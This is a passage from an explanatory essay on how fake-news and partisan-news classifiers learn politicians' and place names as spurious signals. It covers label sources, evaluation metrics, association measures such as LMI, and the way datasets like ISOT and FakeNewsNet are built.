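# Politicians' names and place names as signals in fake-news and partisan-news classifiers

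## Fake-news classifiers, the labels they learn from and how they are scored

A fake-news classifier is a program that takes the text of a news item and returns a label such as real or fake, or reliable or unreliable. Related programs separate neutral articles from partisan ones. Developers train these programs on articles that already have labels, and the training procedure looks for patterns in the wording that distinguish one label from the other. That wording includes the names of people, places and organisations, which researchers call named entities. If "Trump" or "Washington" appears mostly under one label, the program can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of truth or falsehood, regardless of what the article reports.

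An invented sentence is enough to follow the process through: "Trump met governors in Washington on Tuesday."

### From words to a verdict

The simplest classifiers count words and ignore their order. They usually drop very common words as well, which leaves five here: trump, met, governors, washington and tuesday. Plain counts would favour words that appear everywhere, so most systems use TF-IDF weighting (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word a higher value the fewer articles contain it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of one widely used news collection, uses a standard form. A word that occurs *c* times in an article gets the value

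(1 + ln *c*) × (ln[(1 + *N*) / (1 + *d*)] + 1)

where *N* is the number of training articles and *d* is the number of them that contain the word. The program then divides each value by the square root of the sum of all the squared values, so that long articles do not get larger values merely for being long.

Logistic regression turns these values into a verdict. Every word has one weight, positive if the word points towards fake and negative if it points towards real. The program multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products (and a constant, here zero) to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability of being fake, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Training means adjusting the weights until the probabilities fit the labels of the training articles as closely as possible, with a penalty on very large weights. With 999 training articles and invented counts and weights, the sentence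 comes out like this:

| Word | Training articles containing it | Value after scaling | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trump | 399 | 0.24 | +2.5 | +0.60 |
| washington | 199 | 0.33 | −2.0 | −0.65 |
| tuesday | 99 | 0.41 | −2.0 | −0.83 |
| met | 99 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| governors | 9 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −0.88, which gives a probability of 0.29. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the output is "real". The sentence "Trump met no governors in Washington on Tuesday" denies the meeting but also gets 0.29, because common lists of words to drop include "no".

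The weights are made up, but their directions have precedents. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression on the headlines of FakeNewsNet, a collection of political and celebrity news. The five words most strongly associated with the "unreliable" label included "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". In the collection that Verma audited, weekday names like those that open news-agency reports were associated with the "real" label, and "washington" was among the thousand words with the largest weights.

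A fine-tuned transformer is a neural network trained first on a large body of general text and then on labelled articles. It splits the text into word pieces and, layer by layer, recomputes a numerical representation of each piece from the pieces around it. "Trump" therefore has no single fixed weight, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence, and a "no" can change the result. This flexibility often improves accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues split a collection at random into training and test articles, logistic regression on headlines got 77 per cent of the labels right, a transformer on the same headlines 85 per cent, and a transformer with headline and article 97 per cent. However, the developer loses the list of weights, one per word, that anyone can read and check.

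### False, unreliable and partisan

"Fake news" is a loose term for at least four different things. A false claim is a single statement that contradicts the facts. A fabricated article is a whole news item about something that did not happen. In *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) distinguish these fabrications from satire and from hoaxes, which are meant to be picked up by real news sites. An unreliable outlet is a publisher with a poor record, though any given article it publishes may be accurate. A hyperpartisan article is an extremely one-sided one, by the definition Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) adopt in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*. Zhou and colleagues avoid the word "fake" because it implies an intention to deceive, which a dataset rarely establishes.

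An article can be partisan and true. Suppose the meeting with the governors took place and a website wrote, "Trump hauled governors to Washington on Tuesday for another of his tedious lectures." The sentence is obviously slanted, but it reports a real event. Such articles are common. Potthast and colleagues studied articles that nine political publishers posted on Facebook over seven weekdays in September 2016 and that BuzzFeed journalists had checked claim by claim. The journalists' guidance let writers interpret events in their own way, provided they did not misrepresent or invent anything. The journalists rated 458 of the 801 articles from the six hyperpartisan publishers as mostly true.

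A story can also be neutral in tone and false. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues asked crowd workers to write false versions of genuine stories in a journalistic style. One genuine story reported that the Nintendo Switch games console would launch in March for $299. In the false version, Nintendo offers it at an introductory price of $99 for two months, with 250,000 units available. Apart from a last line urging readers to buy, the false version reads like any other technology story.

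Hyperpartisanship and falsehood overlap in practice, which makes them easy to confuse in a dataset. Potthast and colleagues counted as fake the 299 articles that journalists had rated either mostly false or a mixture of true and false. A program that flagged every article from the six hyperpartisan publishers would catch 291 of these, but would also wrongly flag those publishers' 458 true articles.

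### Who supplies the labels

Fake-news labels can apply to claims, articles or publishers. PolitiFact, which is part of the Poynter Institute (Poynter, *PolitiFact*), rates claims by politicians and others who speak up in American politics, but does not rate opinions. According to Adair's *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013), a staff writer researches the claim and proposes a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The ratings are True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. Researchers use the scale as a benchmark. For example, *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) uses 1,165 PolitiFact claims from 2021 to 2024 and converts the six ratings to numbers from 0 to 5.

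Most classifiers need two labels, however, so researchers have to divide the scale. Verma labels Mostly False and below as fake and Half True and above as real, but concedes that this boundary is debatable. Ratings from different fact-checkers also don't correspond, because each site and each dataset defines its own, as *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes.

Article-level labels mark a particular story as true or false, and they are expensive to produce. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) took the labels in *FakeNewsNet* from fact-checkers' verdicts, using PolitiFact for politics and GossipCop for entertainment. GossipCop, a site that is now defunct, scored celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted every story below 5 as fake. Almost 90 per cent of GossipCop's stories scored below 5, which left too few true ones, so they added articles from the entertainment outlet E! Online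 and counted all of them as real because the outlet is well known and trusted. Zhou and colleagues list FakeNewsNet as an article-level dataset, which is generous for its real entertainment news because those labels are based on the publisher's name.

A publisher-level label is a label for a whole outlet that the makers of a dataset copy to every article the outlet publishes. These labels usually come from two organisations that rate news sites, Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. Media Bias/Fact Check had reviewed 10,808 sources by July 2026, according to its *About This Data*. Its reviewers assess at least ten headlines and five full stories per outlet and score political leaning and factual reporting separately, according to its *Methodology*. However, the factual score is based 40 per cent on failed fact checks, 25 per cent on sourcing, 25 per cent on transparency and 10 per cent on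 one-sidedness, so an outlet loses some factual standing for being partisan.

NewsGuard scores sites on nine pass-or-fail criteria worth 100 points in total and calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60, according to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. It does not rate the opinions a site expresses. Avoiding false content at a significant level earns 22 points, the most of any criterion. The other criteria cover practices, so a site that published nothing false and gathered its news responsibly could still score 55 if it failed the criteria for correcting errors, separating news from opinion, disclosing its owners, labelling advertisements and naming its editors. Researchers also set their own cutoffs. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) treats outlets scoring 30 or lower as low-credibility and those above 60 as mainstream.

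Publisher-level labels are popular because they allow much larger datasets. The PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet has 1,056 articles, while the 2018 edition of NELA, which takes its labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, has about 713,000. But publisher-level labels are wrong for some articles. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a September 2018 *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was reliable and similar to the BBC's that day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check rated the *Daily Mail* low for factual reporting.

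Labelling news by the credibility of its source is reasonable in some cases. When a post first circulates, no verdict on its claim exists yet, so a platform can act only on the source's credibility. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) makes this argument for its own labels on posts from X. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) rate whole outlets instead of individual articles. Both papers use the label as a measure of the source. The problem arises when a dataset presents an outlet's rating as a fact about each story. Media Bias/Fact Check asks researchers to keep to the "intended source-level scope" of its data.

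### Scoring a classifier

Researchers test a classifier on labelled articles that they kept out of training, and compare its outputs with the labels. Each comparison has four possible outcomes. The counts below are from Verma's test of a linear classifier, which adds up one weight per word, as logistic regression does. "Positive" means fake.

| | Output: fake | Output: real |
|---|---|---|
| Label: fake | 3,536 true positives | 44 false negatives |
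| Label: real | 24 false positives | 4,162 true negatives |

All the common measures except AUC follow from these four numbers.

| Measure | What it gives | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all outputs that match the label | 7,698 / 7,766 | 99.1% |
| Precision | Share of articles flagged as fake that have the label fake | 3,536 / 3,560 | 99.3% |
| Recall | Share of fake articles that the program flags | 3,536 / 3,580 | 98.8% |
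| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 7,072 / 7,140 | 0.990 |
| False-positive rate | Share of real articles wrongly flagged as fake | 24 / 4,186 | 0.6% |
| False-negative rate | Share of fake articles that slip through | 44 / 3,580 | 1.2% |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fake article a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; Verma's classifier reached 0.9995. AUC does not depend on the cut-off used to turn scores into labels, so it can be high even when a badly placed cut-off makes the classifier mislabel many articles.

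Precision depends heavily on how much of the news is fake. In this test the share was 46 per cent. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, ran on 10,000 articles of which only 100 were fake, it would flag about 99 of the fake ones and about 57 of the 9,900 real ones, and precision would drop to a little under two thirds. Each false positive is a legitimate article that a platform might suppress, so it also matters which sources are wrongly flagged. Researchers who look for political bias compare error rates between left-leaning and right-leaning sources.

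All of these figures measure agreement with the labels, so any flaws in the labels affect the figures too. On a test set with publisher-level labels, a program that classifies the *Daily Mail*'s accurate report of the lawsuit as unreliable is counted as correct.

### What a text-only classifier has to go on

Potthast and colleagues divide fake-news detection into checking the content against outside knowledge, tracing how an item spreads through social networks, and analysing how it is written. A classifier that receives only the text cannot do the first two. To check whether Trump met the governors or what the Nintendo console cost, someone would have to consult a schedule, a photograph, a second report or a price list. A transformer retains some facts from its earlier training, but they hardly help with a meeting that took place last Tuesday. The classifier therefore has to rely mostly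 on how the article is written and what it mentions.

Verma's results fit this account. The words most strongly associated with real news were common in news-agency prose, such as "said" and "factbox", while those associated with fake news were left over from web pages, such as "video" and "getty images". Verma then tested three classifiers trained on that collection on LIAR, a dataset of short statements with PolitiFact ratings. Their AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing, and none matched the 56 per cent accuracy of calling every statement real. The comparison is somewhat harsh because LIAR's statements average 18 words and the training articles 415, so the format changed along with the source. But Potthast and colleagues found a similar limit using full articles from a single collection. Using writing style, they separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1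 of 0.78, but fake from real ones with an F1 of only 0.46.

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues reached higher accuracies, of up to 78 per cent. In the set that included the console story, the crowd workers were told to keep the topic and names of the original, so a classifier could not easily use names to tell false stories from true ones. But the most useful features there were measures of readability, and because crowd workers wrote all the false versions and journalists wrote all the true ones, the classifier may have learned to distinguish the two groups of writers.

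## Measuring how strongly a name is tied to a label

A word *w* is a marker of a label *l* if the share of the word's occurrences that fall under the label, p(*l*|*w*), is greater than the label's share of all word occurrences, p(*l*). If 40 per cent of all the words in a collection come from fake articles, a senator's name with 60 per cent of its occurrences in fake articles is a marker of fake news. So is a name with 45 per cent, even though most of its occurrences are in real articles.

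### Local mutual information

This definition gives the direction of a tie but not its strength. The simplest measure of strength is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, log(p(*l*|*w*)/p(*l*)). PMI is zero if the word has no tie to the label, positive for a marker, and negative for a word that is rarer under the label than expected. But PMI ignores how often the word occurs. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) points out that a strict PMI ranking puts words that occur only once at the top, because 100 per cent of their occurrences fall under one label.

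Local mutual information (LMI) adds the missing factor:

LMI(*w*,*l*) = p(*w*,*l*) · log(p(*l*|*w*)/p(*l*))

Here p(*w*,*l*) is the share of all word occurrences in the dataset that are of this word and under this label. LMI comes from linguists' work on word pairs. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, applied it to FEVER, a set of claims that crowd workers wrote for testing fact-checking programs. They preferred LMI to p(*l*|*w*) alone, the share of a phrase's occurrences that fall under the label, because that share favours rare phrases. The phrase with the highest LMI for refuted claims was "did not", and 83 per cent of its occurrences were under that label.

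A hypothetical dataset has 100,000 phrase occurrences, half of them in fake articles. One name occurs 100 times, 90 of them in fake articles, so p(*w*,*l*) is 0.0009 and p(*l*|*w*) is 0.9. With natural logarithms, its LMI for the fake label is 0.0009 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.000529, or 529 millionths. Another name occurs five times, always in fake articles, so its LMI is 0.00005 × ln(1/0.5), or about 35 millionths. PMI ranks the rarer name higher, at 0.693 against 0.588, but five occurrences are weak evidence. If each were equally likely to fall in a fake or a real article, all five would fall in fake articles one time in 32.

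LMI has its own weakness. Suppose a third phrase, "have been", occurs 2,000 times, 56 per cent of them in fake articles.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Share fake | PMI | LMI (millionths) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent name | 100 | 90% | 0.588 | 529 | 8.0 |
| Rare name | 5 | 100% | 0.693 | 35 | 2.2 |
| "have been" | 2,000 | 56% | 0.113 | 1,269 | 5.4 |

"Have been" has the highest LMI although it is only weakly associated with the fake label. An LMI score should therefore always appear with p(*l*|*w*), so that readers can tell whether a high score reflects a strong association with the label or just a frequent phrase.

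LMI also has no threshold above which a tie counts as established. Some researchers set one by hand. In *AmbiFC* (2021), for example, LMI covers only word pairs that occur more than 50 times. Gardner and colleagues propose a significance test instead, which gives the last column of the table:

*z* = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/*n*)

In this formula, p̂ is the observed share under the label, p₀ is the share expected if there is no tie (0.5 in the example), and *n* is the number of occurrences. Anyone who tests thousands of words will find some large *z* values by chance, so the threshold has to rise with the size of the vocabulary. For the 28,000 words in one of Gardner and colleagues' datasets, their correction sets the threshold at a *z* of about 5. Only the frequent name exceeds it, and by a wide margin. For the rare name, *z* is only a rough guide anyway, because the formula assumes a large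 *n*.

Both LMI and *z* treat every occurrence as a separate piece of evidence. But an article that mentions a senator usually repeats the name several times, so 100 occurrences may come from only 15 articles. In a small dataset, counting articles is safer than counting occurrences.

### Names in four English-language datasets

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) give the fullest set of LMI tables for fake-news data in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*. They ranked two-word phrases in four datasets from different periods and listed the top ten for each label. The table below has most of the names of people and places from those lists, each followed by its LMI in millionths and the share of its occurrences under the label it marks.

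| Dataset | Markers of fake | Markers of real |
|---|---|---|
| 7,861 fact-checked claims, 2007–2015 | barack obama (365; 69%), scott walker (258; 81%), hillary clinton (159; 67%) | mitt romney (218; 69%), rhode island (190; 75%), new jersey (177; 67%), john mccain (167; 73%) |
| 251 articles on the 2016 US election | donald trump (605; 42%), hillary clinton (440; 50%), united states (258; 51%), bill clinton (208; 70%), ted cruz (149; 80%) | mr. trump (80; 94%), george w. (76; 90%), new york (70; 77%) |
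| 500 celebrity stories, mostly 2016–2017 | brad pitt (163; 63%), kate middleton (124; 88%), the weeknd (119; 62%), kanye west (113; 56%) | none |
| 10,700 Covid posts, 2020 | donald trump (569; 98%), bill gates (355; 100%), president trump (315; 100%) | none |

Murayama and colleagues conclude that names of people tend to go with the fake label and common phrases with the real one. This pattern is clear in the celebrity stories and the Covid posts, where the top phrases for real news include "i think" and "total number". It is less clear in the fact-checked claims, where "mitt romney" is the top phrase for real claims. Of its occurrences, 69 per cent are under the real label, the same share that "barack obama" has under fake. The two labels are nearly equal in size, so Obama's higher LMI mostly reflects how often claims mention him. The names in that dataset also do not divide neatly by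 party. Obama and Clinton are Democrats and Romney and McCain are Republicans, but the politician's name with the strongest lean towards fake is Scott Walker, then the Republican governor of Wisconsin.

In the election data, "donald trump" tops the list for fake articles, although only 42 per cent of its occurrences are in them. This is possible because fake articles supply an even smaller share of all the phrases in the dataset. That share must be below 41 per cent, since "have been" is also on the list with 41 per cent. Fake articles make up 123 of the 251 articles, or 49 per cent, so they are evidently shorter than the rest. "Donald trump" is therefore a marker of fake news by the definition above, but a weak one. Its high LMI is due to its frequency, so the ranking is misleading without the percentages.

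Trump's name also marks both labels, so the tie is to the way the name is written as much as to the person. Real articles contain 94 per cent of the occurrences of "mr. trump" and 82 per cent of those of "trump has", which is also on the list for real news. "Mr." is a courtesy title that some newspapers use as house style. A program that counts single words would merge all these mentions into one weight for "trump", while one that counts pairs could learn opposite weights for "donald trump" and "mr. trump".

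The dataset has only 251 articles, so a single article can put a phrase on the list. "Smug style" ranks seventh for real news and occurs only under that label, but it seems to be a phrase that one essay repeats. The names at the bottom of the election lists might also be there because of one or two articles.

Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, found similar tendencies in a much larger set of claims, 23,786 statements that PolitiFact rated between 2010 and 2024. Schlicht counted statements rated True or Mostly True as accurate and those rated False or Pants on Fire as misinformation, then ranked the named entities in each group by frequency and compared the ranks. With some exceptions, presidents and presidential candidates ranked higher in misinformation, and US states ranked higher in accurate statements. This agrees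 with "rhode island" and "new jersey" in Murayama and colleagues' list. But the two results are not independent, because PolitiFact also checked some of the older claims.

In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could predict labels from marker words alone, which a list of markers does not show. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as "the". They then compared its score with the score from random guessing in proportion to how often each label occurs. If the classifier does much better than guessing with only 40 words and no context, the dataset has a problem.

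Twelve datasets failed, including the celebrity stories. Six were made up of short claims or posts and six of longer texts. The clearest case was TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets. Nearly all its tweets that mention politicians are labeled false, and only those with "Trump" vary much. Tweets with "michigan" are also consistently labeled false, while those with "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled true. Thibault and colleagues point out that tweets about politicians are not all false in the real world.

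LIAR, the collection of PolitiFact statements, passed. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' crowd-written stories also passed, which is expected because each false story keeps the names of a true one. A dataset can pass and still contain markers, because the test excludes names outside the top 40 words. Schlicht's results suggest that PolitiFact statements do contain ties between names and ratings, but these are too weak, or spread over too many names, for a few frequent words to predict the rating.

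### How a tie changes over time

Obama's name is tied to the fake label in claims from before 2016, and Trump's is in posts from 2020. One explanation is that false claims tend to be about whoever holds or seeks the presidency, so the name changes over time but the office doesn't. Schlicht's data support this. He divided the statements into five-year periods, ranked the entities in each, and compared the lists using a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For misinformation, the similarity between 2010–2014 and 2020–2024 was 0.23 for individual entities but 0.81 for types of entity, such as person, organisation or date. Murayama and colleagues start from the same idea in their masking experiment, which replaces a politician's name with the office held.

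A tie can also reverse. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted how many items from the Chinese social network Weibo mentioned particular people, places and companies, and what share of those items was fake. They did this to motivate a method for removing the influence of names. Unlike LMI, their table counts each item once, however often it repeats the name. These are six of its ten entries:

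| Name | Share fake, 2010–2017 | Share fake, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 items | 67% of 144 items |
| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 items | 89% of 95 items |
| Nanjing | 69% of 158 items | 8% of 51 items |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 items | 27% of 59 items |
| Beijing | 51% of 543 items | 32% of 197 items |
| Apple | 62% of 66 items | 74% of 86 items |

Whether a name marks fake or real news depends on how much of the whole collection was fake. Zhu and colleagues do not give that share with the table, but in their experimental data it was 25 per cent for 2010–2017 and 20 per cent for 2018. If the same shares apply here, Trump's name went from marking real news to marking fake news, and Nanjing's went the other way. Both reversals would hold even if half of all items had been fake. Beijing and Hong Kong are less clear, because both still mark fake news in 2018 on these baselines,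 Hong Kong only just, but would have switched to marking real news on a higher one. Apple's name leans towards fake news in both periods.

The first figure for Trump is based on 29 items over eight years, of which one was fake. A single wrong label could double the percentage or reduce it to zero. The "3 per cent" is very imprecise, with a usual 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 18 per cent, but the change is not in doubt, because even 18 per cent is far below the 67 per cent of 2018.

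The eight earlier items that mentioned Messi were all real, but this is not good evidence that his name marked real news. If a quarter of all items were fake, eight items would all be real about one time in ten by chance. His name was a strong marker of fake news in 2018, when about 85 of the 95 items that mentioned him were fake.

Even the larger counts may overstate the evidence. All 53 items that mentioned McDonald's in 2018 were fake, up from 54 per cent of 24 items in the earlier period. The 53 items look more like versions of a few rumours than separate inventions. Zhu and colleagues also chose these ten entities as illustrations, so the table shows that large reversals happen but not how common they are.

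### Association, use and error

All the evidence so far comes from counting words in labelled texts, except for Thibault and colleagues' test, which measures how well the words predict the labels. Counts can establish that a name is associated with a label. The claims that a classifier uses the name and that it is wrong to do so each need their own evidence.

The strength of association between a name and a label in a dataset doesn't show how much a particular trained classifier uses that name. A classifier may rely little on the name if other words in the same texts also indicate the label. In the Covid posts, "bill gates" appeared only in fake posts, but so did "a video". Conversely, a transformer may treat a name as a sign of fake news because of its earlier training on general text, even if the name is evenly spread across the labels in the news dataset.

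Finding out whether a program uses a name requires changing the name and seeing whether the output changes. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check news claims against evidence, includes such a test. It replaces real names with invented ones, such as "Trump" with "Wannetta", throughout the claim, the evidence and the background, so the correct verdict should stay the same. It then measures the overturn rate, the proportion of verdicts that change.

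When a word is statistically associated with a label, models often use it to predict that label. Gardner and colleagues gave trained models inputs that contained only one word. The models' task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so a single word should reveal almost nothing about the correct label. Yet in one dataset, the models' average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with it than for weakly associated words. In another dataset, the difference was only about 2 points. These models were not news classifiers, and because the size of the effect varies, it has to be measured for each model and dataset.

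Whether a classifier is wrong to use a name depends on what the label means. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant because a positive review stays positive if the name changes. The word "not" is necessary because removing it can reverse the meaning, though it doesn't determine the label on its own. A model should ignore irrelevant features but has to use necessary ones together with the rest of the sentence.

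A name in a news article can be irrelevant to the label or necessary for it. It is irrelevant if the label comes from the publisher, because the *Daily Mail* keeps its rating whoever its article is about. But a label about truth depends on the name, since "Trump met governors in Washington on Tuesday" may be true while the same sentence about Messi is false. A name-swap test on a program that sees only the text can therefore show that the program uses the name, but a changed prediction is not automatically a mistake. Such a program cannot check who met whom, so it can use the name only as a general sign of truth or falsehood, not to establish whether the named person did what the article says.

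Gardner and colleagues are stricter, arguing that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even that between "amazing" and a positive review, because context can always reverse it. They grant that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants reviews sorted accurately, but they object to treating the result as evidence of understanding.

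Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this treats very different correlations alike. His example is a set of restaurant reviews in which pizza mostly gets praise and sushi mostly gets criticism. "Pizza" is then informative about the verdict, but replacing it with "sushi" would leave a review's verdict unchanged. "Delicious" is informative because it helps to make the review positive. Such a word may still show no correlation with the verdict. If reviewers wrote "isn't" as often as "is", for praise and criticism alike, "delicious" would be equally common in positive and negative reviews, yet swapping it for "disappointing" would still reverse the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that counts cannot identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the subject. This seems right for names. An LMI table can point to names worth testing, but deciding whether a program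 should respond to them requires understanding how the labels came about.

### When a name is real evidence

There is a serious objection to calling such ties errors. People who invent political stories write about the politicians readers care about, and in an election year those are the candidates. If false stories do cluster around a candidate, the name is evidence, much as the word "lottery" is evidence that an email is a scam. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) makes a related point about two sets of fact-checked claims, LIAR and MultiFC, the second of which is the source of Murayama and colleagues' 2007–2015 data. The claims in both come from real events and their biases reflect political viewpoints, whereas the biases in FEVER come from shortcuts that the crowd workers took. Schlicht's finding about presidents and candidates, based on 15 years of ratings,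 also suggests that the clustering is not just an accident of one dataset.

The objection has some merit, but the evidence is weak. About 52 per cent of the claims from 2007 to 2015 were fake, while 69 per cent of the occurrences of "barack obama" were in fake claims. His name therefore roughly doubled the odds that a claim was fake, from about 1.1 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. That could plausibly reflect what people were making up at the time, although the data cover only the claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. But in the Covid posts, "donald trump" raised the odds about fiftyfold, and it is hard to believe that 98 per cent of everything posted about Trump and Covid was false.

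Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. Given the baselines from Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the odds that a Weibo item was fake fell to about a ninth if it named Trump in 2010–2017, but rose almost eightfold if it named him in 2018. A classifier that had correctly learned the earlier association would have applied it in the wrong direction in 2018.

Even while a name remains tied to the fake label, it is poor grounds for flagging an item if fake items are rare. If 1 per cent of the items on a platform are fake and a politician's name doubles the odds that an item is fake, a program that flagged every item with that name would be wrong in about 98 cases out of 100.

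## How the construction of datasets ties names and places to labels

A dataset for fake-news classifiers needs both fake and real articles. Researchers rarely find enough of both in one source, so they usually take the fake articles from one source and the real ones from another. Any difference between the sources, including which people and places they write about, then becomes a difference between the articles labeled fake and those labeled real.

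### Real news from a single agency

The clearest case is ISOT, the collection that Verma audited. All of its 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters. Its 23,481 fake ones come from websites on PolitiFact's and Wikipedia's lists of fake-news sources, according to *Sources Matter* (Wang, 2021), a comparison of nine fake-news datasets. The collectors relied on these lists rather than strictly fact-checking the articles.

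Verma found the name "Reuters" in 99.21 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. Labelling an article real if it contains "Reuters" and fake otherwise would therefore be correct about 99.6 per cent of the time.

A news agency report opens with a dateline that gives the place it was filed from, as in "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -". A program that counts words splits this into "washington" and "reuters", so a developer who deletes only the agency's name leaves the city's name in the data.

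Suppose a dataset has 1,000 real and 1,000 fake articles, and 200 of each mention Washington in the body of the text. If 300 of the real articles also have a Washington dateline, and 60 of those mention the city in the body too, the word occurs in 440 real articles and 200 fake ones. The datelines have raised the share of real articles among those containing "washington" from 50 to 69 per cent. The same happens with any other city from which the agency regularly files reports.

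Datelines are not the whole explanation. Verma deleted them along with the agency's name, and "washington" was still among the thousand words with the largest weights. The two halves of ISOT also seem to differ in what they cover. Each article has a subject field, a category stored alongside the text:

| Label | Categories and number of articles |
|---|---|
| Real | politicsNews (11,272), worldnews (10,145) |
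| Fake | News (9,050), politics (6,841), left-news (4,459), Government News (1,570), US_News (783), Middle-east (778) |

No category in ISOT occurs under both labels, so a classifier that Verma gave only the category field got every label right. The field is weaker evidence that the articles themselves differ, because "politicsNews" and "politics" cover much the same subject. But 47 per cent of the real articles are world news, while the only fake category with a foreign subject holds 3 per cent of the fake articles. The names of foreign capitals and leaders are therefore probably signals of real news, unless the large fake category "News" contains many foreign stories.

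The two halves also cover different periods. About one in eight of the fake articles (2,926) has a date outside the range of the real ones. Someone who was in the news only at those times can appear only under the fake label. Duplicates also distort the name counts, because every copy adds to the count of each name in it. Verma found 6,026 duplicate texts among the fake articles and 225 among the real ones.

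The real and fake halves of ISOT differ in so many ways that a few common words are enough to tell them apart. In the 40-word test by Thibault and colleagues, a classifier scored 91.8 on ISOT, where guessing would give about 50.

### What fact-checkers choose to check

Using verdicts on individual articles avoids the problem of a single source, but the dataset then depends on which articles fact-checkers choose. They have time for only a few stories, so they pick prominent, doubtful ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, point out that sites such as Snopes, PolitiFact and GossipCop concentrate on misinformation they can verify. Datasets built from their verdicts therefore contain too few true items, and researchers often make up the shortfall with articles from a few mainstream publishers.

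Suppose websites publish 10,000 stories about an actor in a year, and 1,000 of them are false. A fact-checking site examines 100 that look doubtful and finds 90 false. Researchers use those 90 as their fake news and add 300 true stories from an entertainment magazine, five of which mention the actor. In their dataset, 90 of the 95 stories about him are fake, although 90 per cent of the stories published about him are true. Every verdict is correct, but the actor's name becomes a marker of fake news because the researchers chose the fake stories by one method and the real ones by another.

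Shu and colleagues built FakeNewsNet's celebrity news in much this way, using fake stories that GossipCop had debunked and real ones from E! Online. Their method of finding the fake articles strengthened the tie to names. GossipCop did not link to the stories it debunked, so the researchers searched for them using GossipCop's headlines. From the headline "Jennifer Aniston, Brad Pitt NOT 'Just Married' Despite Report", their software extracted the two names and the quoted words, and searched for "Jennifer Aniston Brad Pitt Just Married". A search like this favours pages that contain the celebrities' names. The researchers collected the real articles directly from E! Online, without a search query.

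The effect is visible in the logistic regression that Zhou and colleagues trained on FakeNewsNet's headlines. These are the five words with the largest weights in each direction:

| Points towards unreliable | Points towards reliable |
|---|---|
| trump, brad, pitt, jenner, jennifer | season, at, 2018, the, awards |

The words on the left are all names, while those on the right are function words, a year and words about television seasons and award ceremonies. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to how the fact-checkers selected articles. Most of the unreliable articles have clickbait headlines about celebrities, whereas reliable outlets write calmer headlines that mention fewer celebrities and use a wider range of words.

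"Trump" may also be associated with the fake label because FakeNewsNet combines two collections with different proportions of fake news. In the political part, 432 of 1,056 articles are fake, or 41 per cent. In the much larger entertainment part, 5,323 of 22,140 are fake, or 24 per cent. If Trump's name appeared only in the political part, and in the same share of real and fake articles there, 41 per cent of the articles naming him would be fake, compared with 25 per cent of the whole dataset. His name would then help a classifier predict the fake label across the dataset, even though it would not help distinguish real political articles from fake ones.

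Searching also retrieves some wrong articles. Zhou and colleagues found an article labeled "unreliable" that quotes celebrities' tweets about a deadly truck attack in Manhattan. Nothing in it seems to justify the label, and the researchers suspect that the search returned the wrong page. Either way, the article adds to the count of "New York" under the unreliable label.

A fact-checker's interests can carry over to every dataset built from its verdicts. In two collections of celebrity news, Wang found that phrases such as "she wants" and the word "herself" were associated with fake stories, which suggests that the fake stories were more often about women. But both collections rely on GossipCop, so Wang warns that the pattern may be peculiar to that site.

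A place name can also be tied to the real label. MM-COVID is a multilingual collection of claims about the pandemic, drawn from fact-checking agencies and reliable media. Thibault and colleagues found that 142 of its 143 items containing "india" are labelled true. Most of the items about India probably came from the reliable media, since it is unlikely that nearly everything people said about Covid in India was accurate.

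### One label for a whole outlet

When articles are labeled by publisher, fact-checkers don't need to select them, so the dataset can include everything an outlet publishes. The outlet's choice of subjects then determines which names appear under its label.

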